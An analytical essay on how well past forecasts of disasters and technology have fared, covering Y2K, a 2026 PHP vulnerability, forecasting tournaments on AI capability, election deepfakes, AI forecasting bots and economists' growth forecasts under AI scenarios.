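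In late 1998, experts expected 2 to 3% of the chips built into equipment such as lifts and power stations to fail. A year later, analysis of tests put the figure at 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. Repairs cannot explain the difference, so the experts had exaggerated the danger from these chips. But in surveys before the date change, more than 70% of companies said they had already had year-2000 faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them. So the fault was real and common, but usually easy to fix. Luck probably mattered little, although 1 January 2000 was a Saturday, which gave technicians a weekend before most offices opened.

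EUISS counts the warnings about the year-2000 fault and the ozone layer as successes. The case for ozone is much stronger. Chemists knew how certain industrial gases destroyed ozone, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of those gases. Scientists then measured the amounts in the air levelling off and later declining, so they can estimate fairly well what would have happened without the agreement.

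### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A similar argument began in October 2026 over PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Security researchers, helped by AI, had found two flaws that could let attackers take over a web server. Details leaked two days before a fix was due, and the PHP Foundation rushed it out on 21 October. Britain's cyber security agency advised anyone who could not install the fix to take their systems offline, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took sites down. Japanese banks also went offline, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026).

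Three weeks later, the feared wave of break-ins had not come. Attackers had made millions of attempts, but investigators had confirmed only a handful of successes. In the most serious, suspected Chinese hackers took over 25 servers and got into a network affiliated with the US government (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, 2026). Six weeks after the fix, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), a video for the trade publication TechTarget, whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

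People fixed their servers very unevenly, which provides a rough test. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites that did not yet show a fixed version on 22 October. Two days after the fix came out, 96% of the sites on selected networks where the hosting company installs updates showed a fixed version, compared with 13% of those on cloud servers that owners update themselves. After two weeks the cloud figure was only 23%. These are minimum figures, because some fixed servers do not report a new version number. In mid-November more than half of the 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

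The difficulty of the attack explains the small number of confirmed break-ins better than repairs alone, because so many servers were still open to attack. An attacker needed to know how the target's particular copy of PHP arranged its memory, and a wrong guess usually crashed the program. The security firm GreyNoise set up decoy servers and by 28 October had recorded 209,276 attempts and two successes, both from the same attacker (GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026)).

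Prevention and luck may still have played a part. Two security firms had working attack programs but did not publish them. The security commentator Adrian Sanabria wrote in the second week that defenders had "lucked out" because the programs in circulation didn't work, but thought someone would eventually write one that did. A stronger test would compare break-ins on patched and unpatched servers of the same kind, but the published figures don't allow that.

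It may also be too early to count the harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out that one version of the attack could read passwords from a server's memory without leaving malicious software behind, and that thieves often use stolen passwords weeks later. Most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed said break-ins of all kinds rose sharply in October, often by 30 to 100% (The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026)). Many of these firms sell protection against hackers, but if their figures are right, the broader warning that AI would help attackers was much better founded than the panic about PHP.

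### How little one non-event shows

Survivors cannot learn the risk of extinction from failed predictions like the one in *R.U.R.*, because nobody is left to record a correct one. If each of 1,000 planets had a 50% chance of losing its whole population in a given century, about 500 would survive, and historians on all of them would find that every past prediction of extinction had been wrong. If the chance were 1%, about 990 would survive, and their historians would find the same thing.

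Researchers disagree about whether survival is evidence of a low risk. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that people tend to underestimate dangers that would have left nobody to observe them. Critics reply that survival is still more likely when the risk is low, so it should count as ordinary evidence. The dispute matters less for wars and epidemics that leave many survivors, because those appear in the historical record.

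Even as ordinary evidence, one non-event says little about small risks. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk of a disaster is 10% or 1%, and the disaster does not happen. This outcome had a 90% chance if the higher figure was right and a 99% chance if the lower one was. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the risk was 10% is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 0.48$$

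The probability has fallen only from 50% to 48%. It would take about 31 independent non-events of this kind to bring it below 5%. The same arithmetic applies to the probabilities of AI catastrophe given in forecasting tournaments.

But if the predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, that is strong evidence against a confident warning. The table repeats the calculation for higher claimed risks, comparing each with a rival estimate of 1% that seemed equally likely to be right at first.

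| Risk claimed | Probability that the claim was right, after no disaster |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Ehrlich's famine predictions belong near the bottom of this table and the Asilomar meeting at the top, though Asilomar may not belong in the table at all because its participants did not agree on a probability.

### Warnings that no outcome could count against

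Some people who warn of disaster count themselves right if it happens and say their warning worked if it doesn't. Their prediction can't fail, so neither outcome is a reason to trust them more. Quiggin noticed that advisers who recommended expensive repairs for the year-2000 bug could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, while a sceptic risked blame, and possibly a lawsuit, for any failure.

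A forecaster can avoid this by saying beforehand what will happen where people ignore the warning. The Senate committee did so when it named Italy and other countries as likely trouble spots. Its prediction was wrong, but it was specific enough that others could learn from the mistake.

Repeated false alarms also do harm. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that in American areas where the share of false tornado warnings was one standard deviation higher, a tornado would be expected to kill 12 to 29% more people, probably because residents were less inclined to take shelter. Forecasters could reduce false alarms by warning only when they were nearly certain, but they would then miss more tornadoes. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, about nine in ten warnings of a 10% risk will be false alarms.

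## Forecasts about AI that can already be scored

Some forecasts about AI are also old enough to check. In the earliest ones, researchers expected human-level machines far too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. By 1985 computers played strong chess and gave advice on a few narrow subjects, but no machine could hold an ordinary conversation or clean a house.

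Simon's more specific forecasts came true late. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, so both took nearly four times as long as predicted. Simon also argued in 1965 that automation would not cause lasting mass unemployment. It hasn't so far, but the machines he expected did not arrive on time, so this is little evidence that he understood their effects.

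Since about 2021, forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. That year the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had forecasters predict the best AI scores on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, the best score was then about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that both AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of very accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about world politics) underestimated progress on such benchmarks from 2021 to 2023.

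### The 2022 tournament

A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, gathered 169 superforecasters and experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It closed in October, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

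By mid-2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 concerned AI's performance on tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. Another question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

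| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they count as little more than one surprise. The chance of all four happening still cannot be higher than that of the least likely one, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

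Experts gave these outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Their knowledge may have helped, but people who work on AI may also be more inclined to expect progress, which would make their forecasts look good whenever progress was fast.

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the true figure was about 10,000. So the participants did not underestimate new technology in general. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines take years to finance and build, whereas a software company can release a better language model within months.

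Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

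The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. If the most accurate participants had held different views about long-run dangers, governments would have had a reason to give those views more weight. The result is only weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant to judging long-run risk, because the participants were similarly skilled and few of the questions concerned AI. But it means that nobody can yet use the tournament's scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

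### A panel of experts and the Riemann hypothesis

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a later project in which the institute asks more questions about AI and its effects. The panel, known as LEAP, consists of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. The surveys began in mid-2025 and are due to continue monthly for at least three years. Each question comes with background figures and a rule for deciding the answer, and the institute pays participants partly according to their accuracy. The typical expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the typical superforecaster spends 90.

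In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (*Wave 2*, 2025). The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven mathematical problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures.

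On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on the proof for about six weeks with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and specialists certified it the next day.

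Under LEAP's rule, AI's help is substantial if a panel of five specialists would call its contribution original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. Alpöge's proof should easily meet this standard, since he says that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he doesn't yet understand the whole proof. But a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof from November 2026 therefore can't count by the end of 2027.

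Whether LEAP's 10% for 2027 is a good forecast thus depends on the rule. Under the official rule, the answer for 2027 will be no, giving a nearly perfect Brier score of (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. If the computer-checked proof counts as the solution, the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which is very bad. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave only 2% for 2027 because he had found the two-year rule. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Many other panel members who gave low figures cited the same rule, so the median does not show how soon they expected AI to be capable of such a proof.

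The outcome of the 2030 forecasts may also depend more on prize procedure than on mathematics. The Clay Institute awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier, more than seven years after publication. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the institute's president told the BBC that its rules predate AI and that it had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize.

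The panel's written reasons are a better guide to whether people foresaw the capability. Many who gave low figures argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known methods, while a Millennium problem requires new concepts that current AI could not produce. The proof is strong evidence against that argument. Many who gave high figures relied on a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians might solve a Millennium problem within a year and a half. The press later identified the problem as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

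Hassabis was close on the timing but named the wrong company. Twenty-two months after Hassabis's remark, on the day he released the Riemann proof, Alpöge also put out a 79-page paper about the Navier–Stokes equations, written with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They claim that a fluid governed by these equations can start out calm and reach infinite speed, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). They had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, and nobody outside the team had reported checking that the computer code matches the real problem.

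Leading mathematicians were also surprised. In October OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had not expected to see even that result in his lifetime. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026).

A median can hide more accurate forecasts, as it did in the Japanese surveys on cloning. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 17 people answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which covers only AI working alone. Their median date was December 2035, but about a quarter of their combined probability fell before 2030. The question remains open because Alpöge steered the work.

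### Coding tests

LEAP's forecasts about programming have been too low as well. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

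The jump was less dramatic than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems, so each correct answer adds almost seven points to the score. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Still, experts had expected models to take another five years to reach GPT-5.2's score.

The panel has also forecast a measure published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's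 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The record can only rise, and companies have released several stronger models since, so all three medians will very probably be too low.

Success on such tests may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks are unusually tidy because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. He compares projections from METR's figures with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. The tasks AI could complete at these companies were much shorter than projected, and at OpenAI their length grew far more slowly than projected between June and October. If he is right, people who project benchmark results onto real work have overestimated what AI can do there, even though forecasters have underestimated progress on the benchmarks themselves.

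### Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2025

Ajeya Cotra, who studies how fast AI is likely to progress, has published scored forecasts of both AI capability and uptake. In December 2024 she answered a survey about what would happen by the end of 2025, and she later reviewed the results on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of research-style mathematics problems, on which the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered.

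Cotra's largest error was on revenue, a measure of uptake. The survey put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at about $4.5 billion, based on December 2024 sales. Cotra predicted that it would reach $17 billion a year later, and it reached $30.5 billion. She notes that this reverses the usual belief that people underestimate AI's benchmark scores and overestimate how useful it will be.

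Part of this error may have come from a bad starting figure. Someone who looked into it told Cotra that revenue in December 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. She had predicted growth by a factor of about 3.8, which from that base would have given about $24 billion, about 20% too low instead of 44%.

LEAP's panel also worked from a doubtful starting figure. The institute told the panel that people in the United States used generative AI in 2% of working hours, but a later version of the same research put the share at 4.1%. The median expert expected the share to reach 18% by the end of 2030. It had risen to 5.7% by August 2025, and at the same rate of increase it would reach about 17% by the end of 2030. The forecast is therefore close to a straight-line projection and will be too low if uptake speeds up.

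Cotra's predictions for the end of 2026 include $110 billion in combined annual revenue. She also listed five tasks that AI would still be unable to do, with about 80% confidence in each. One was to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. After this autumn's run of AI-generated proofs, that prediction has almost certainly failed. One failure would not show that she was overconfident, because someone who is 80% sure of each of five predictions should expect about one to be wrong.

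### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

The best-known forecast of AI's political effects concerned the elections of 2024, when about 70 countries voted. Many people feared that voters would face large numbers of deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, recordings or videos made with AI. In January the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was making it worse. That autumn, Americans who expected people to use AI mostly for bad purposes in the presidential election outnumbered those who expected mostly good uses by nearly eight to one, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024).

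In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *Wired* magazine's database. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice used a copy of it to read his typed messages aloud, and journalists in Venezuela used artificial newsreaders to avoid reprisals.

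For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake made without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. Someone used an AI copy of President Biden's voice in phone calls telling New Hampshire voters not to vote in a primary, but a human impersonator could have recorded the same message. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found that misleading edits and other fakes made without AI were seven times as common as AI-generated ones.

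Kapoor and Narayanan were also judging their own forecast. They had predicted that AI would not cause a disaster of this kind, because the hard part of spreading a lie is getting people to see and believe it. Their analysis has two other weaknesses. A database of known cases leaves out fakes that nobody detected, and a count of fakes doesn't measure how many votes those fakes changed. Still, Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no country where AI-made falsehoods had done anything like the damage people had feared.

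Warnings could have prevented some of the harm. OpenAI's systems refused about 250,000 requests for images of candidates, and American regulators fined the man behind the Biden calls $6 million. But other tools were easy to find, and *AI and the 2024 Elections* describes OpenAI's ban on political uses as ineffective. Prevention is therefore a weaker explanation than Kapoor and Narayanan's, which is that people mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe, however crudely made.

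The fakes have since become more convincing. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake television news report showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She still won with about 63% of the vote, but one landslide is weak evidence of how such a video could affect a close race.

Research since 2024 also suggests that chatbots can shift voters' views in conversation, a danger that the warnings mostly overlooked. In experiments that *Nature* published in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk with a chatbot that argued openly for one candidate. The conversations moved the candidate's opponents toward the candidate by up to about four points on a 100-point scale in the United States, and by about ten in Canada and Poland. Those are large effects for political persuasion. But the researchers recruited people for these conversations,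 and perhaps few voters would choose to talk with a chatbot that disagrees with them.

### Companionship and advice

Companionship may be an effect of AI that hardly any forecaster predicted. Murphy and colleagues report that about 6% of American adults say they use AI at least once a day for company, emotional support or a simulated relationship. The median expert on their panel expects 15% by 2030. But the panel first answered this question in 2025, when millions of people were already using AI this way, so the experts were forecasting the growth of an existing habit.

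Some people anticipated that users would become emotionally attached to AI. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed when his secretary, who knew how it worked, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. The 2013 film *Her* is about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. Forecasters who made lists and estimates mostly focused on other effects. Frey and Osborne treated caring for others as one of the abilities that would protect jobs from machines, and none of the 2022 tournament's scored questions asked about friendship or family life.

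How common AI companionship appears to be depends on whether we count users or messages. In 2025 Aaron Chatterji, David Deming and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities reported that only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Nearly 30% asked for practical guidance, such as teaching, health advice or instructions for a task, and more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. But a person who confides in a chatbot for ten minutes a day may still send it far more messages about recipes and homework.

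The direction of error seems to differ between the steps of a forecast. Since 2021 most capability forecasts have been too low, although Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too high. Forecasts of uptake have erred in both directions. Cotra greatly underestimated revenue, while people who feared a flood of deepfakes overestimated how often campaigns would use them to deceive. Forecasts of direct and wider effects have more often been too dramatic, as with elections and Hinton's advice on radiologists.

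That pattern is far less certain for social effects than for capability. The evidence on social effects comes from a few warnings, chosen largely because they were well known, and covers only a few years. Most of the AI questions scored in the tournaments are about test results or other measures of progress, because those are easy to settle. Nobody has yet scored a large set of forecasts about AI's effects on families, friendships or political life.

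### AI systems as forecasters

AI can now make forecasts itself, and on short-range questions it is almost as good as the best people. Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which programs built on language models, known as bots, answer the same questions as ten professional forecasters with strong records. It chooses the ten best bots by their results on other questions, combines each team's answers, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. The comparison uses a logarithmic score:

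$$\text{score} = 100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right)$$

Each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20 against the professionals. That is roughly the score they would get by giving the correct answer 65% when the professionals gave it 80%. The average was −1.25 in spring 2026, according to Metaculus, and −0.26 in summer 2026, which is equivalent to the bots giving 79.8% when the professionals gave 80%. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that chance could easily explain a gap that small. Professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone separately.

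AI systems beat people in a more open contest, the Metaculus Cup, where they came first, second and fifth in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Their main advantage is probably how much research they can do. A forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model does in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board.

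In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, concluded that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own ongoing test. The institute acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the comparison is indirect, because it last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and had to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*, arguing that AI systems that follow betting markets will overreact to news whenever the markets do.

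*The copier line* supports part of that objection. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters could see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. Of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it, so a program that copied the price would have ranked near the top. A good score on those questions may therefore reflect the judgement of the people who placed the bets. This problem doesn't apply to every result, and it affects human forecasters too.

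Even if AI has fully caught up, these tests cover a narrow kind of question. Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and what petrol would cost in April. All of the tournament's questions had answers within about five months, and the answer to two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions was no. A forecaster can do well on such questions by finding the latest figures and remembering that most things change slowly, but one who always expects little change will miss a technology's most important wider effects.

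Forecasts of social effects are also conditional, because they concern what will happen if people adopt a technology. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. Newer models may do better, and the institute is preparing another test.

Even accurate conditional forecasts would not show that a system can identify causes. Suppose lonely people are more likely to use AI companions. A system could then correctly predict that towns with many users will have more loneliness, even if the companions make nobody lonelier.

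Short-range tournaments also give quick feedback. In spring 2026, bot developers could learn from 297 results within a few months, whereas someone forecasting how AI companions will affect marriage by 2046 must wait twenty years for one. Developers can speed this up by giving a bot only news from before a past event and asking it to forecast that event. But recent training text already describes how the car and the telephone changed society. Testing whether a model could have predicted the aeroplane's effects better than Ogburn would require training it only on text written before 1946.

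## How much confidence the record allows in forecasts of transformative AI

Economists expect AI to become much more capable by 2030, yet they expect the American economy to keep growing at about its usual rate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average.

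It described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%, for a combined 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress.

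The table shows the median economist's forecasts, first overall and then on the assumption that the rapid scenario comes about.

| United States | Recent figure | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults who work or are looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
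| Unemployment rate | about 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40% | 62% |

The changes in the rapid scenario are large but have precedents. The richest tenth last held 80% of American wealth in 1939, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the workforce, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest mainly to ageing and other trends. The economists were very unsure about this scenario, with a typical 80% range for growth in 2050 of 1% to 7% a year.

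Many of them explained their modest growth forecasts by pointing to the long delays before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. Others mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. The last row of the table fits the first explanation, because the median economist expects workers to use AI in only a quarter of their hours in 2030 even if it surpasses people at most tasks by then.

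The overall forecast for working hours already looks low. At the pace that Bick, Blandin and Deming measured in 2025, the share of working hours involving AI would pass 10% in late 2027. Faster uptake wouldn't necessarily mean faster growth, but it would remove one of the economists' main reasons for expecting so little growth. Karger and colleagues also suspect that the survey's prominent display of past figures may have pulled forecasts towards those figures.

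### What the economists disagree about

Two people can forecast different growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become or because they disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that the dispute is mostly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the economists' growth forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, pooled the distributions, and used a standard identity:

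$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S,F)] + E[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid S,F] \mid S)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid S])$$

Here Y is growth, S is the scenario, F is the forecaster, and E means an average. The three terms measure how unsure each forecaster is about growth within a scenario, how far forecasters differ within a scenario, and how far average growth differs between scenarios. For growth in 2030, Karger and colleagues split the last term in two, giving four parts.

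| Source of the spread | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the economists' forecasts comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement. Their disagreement is almost entirely about AI's effects. It accounts for 40% of the spread in forecasts of the share of adults in the workforce in 2050.

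Differing beliefs about capability explain little of the economists' disagreement about growth. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of about 7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Suppose two of them, one at 7% and one at 20%, agree that growth would be 3.3% in that scenario and 2.3% otherwise. Their overall growth forecasts would be 2.37% and 2.5%, only 0.13 points apart. The middle half of the economists' actual forecasts ran from 2% to 3%, a range of 1 point.

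That gap is small because both economists expect even superhuman AI to add only about a percentage point to growth. If both expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, their forecasts would differ by 3.6 points. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes Cunningham's own comparison, in which almost all economists forecast growth below 3% and AI insiders forecast as much as 30%. Both findings could be right, because Karger and colleagues mostly compared economists with other economists.

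Two respondents might also have imagined different machines when reading the rapid scenario, which would make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because the written answers described similar machines. They also found that LEAP's panel, which answered some of the same questions in February 2026, thought the rapid scenario more likely but gave similar economic forecasts. This supports their view that economists' growth forecasts depend little on how capable they expect AI to be.

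### Ratings of AI's importance by 2040

LEAP's panel has also rated how much AI will matter, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (technology of the century), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In April and May 2026, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Levels 9 and 10 together give a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture, which is close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. Superforecasters put that combined chance at about 32%.

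Among people who answered both surveys, the experts' average rating had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 since summer 2025, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer. They answered months before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

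These ratings may be compatible with growth of only 2.5% a year. By most modern estimates, British output grew by no more than about 2% a year during the Industrial Revolution. That was faster than before but slower than American growth today, and it still transformed how people lived. Growth figures can also miss much of what matters to people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert in LEAP's survey of June and July 2026 expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Yet most groups expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat in either case.

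### Whether past failures are a reason to expect little change

The record of technology forecasts doesn't justify the comfort some people take from it. Even if forecasters usually get technology wrong and dramatic forecasts about AI are probably wrong too, it doesn't follow that not much will change. That is also a forecast, and Wise found that such predictions were no more accurate than predictions of change.

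A poor record is a reason to widen a forecast in both directions. For 2025 to 2029, the typical economist gave a 10% chance that annual growth would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 4%. Suppose the true figure had fallen inside similar past ranges only half the time, instead of the expected 80%. If the misses were evenly split, the chances of growth below 1% and above 4% should each rise to 25%. With a bell-shaped distribution around 2.5%, the corrected 80% range would run from about −0.4% to 5.4%.

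Past forecasting errors are a reason to expect less change than forecast only if forecasters mostly overestimated change. Forecasts of AI's social effects may have done so thus far, though the evidence is thin. Since 2021, forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly underestimated progress, as the superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament.

A sceptic can also be right about effects and wrong about capability. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) ridiculed a claim that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 in 10 to 20 years. He pointed out that no robots were doing those jobs. In the nine years since, the number of workers has not fallen by anything close to that much. But Brooks also thought self-improving AI was very distant, partly because no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming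 class. Language models passed that standard within about six years.

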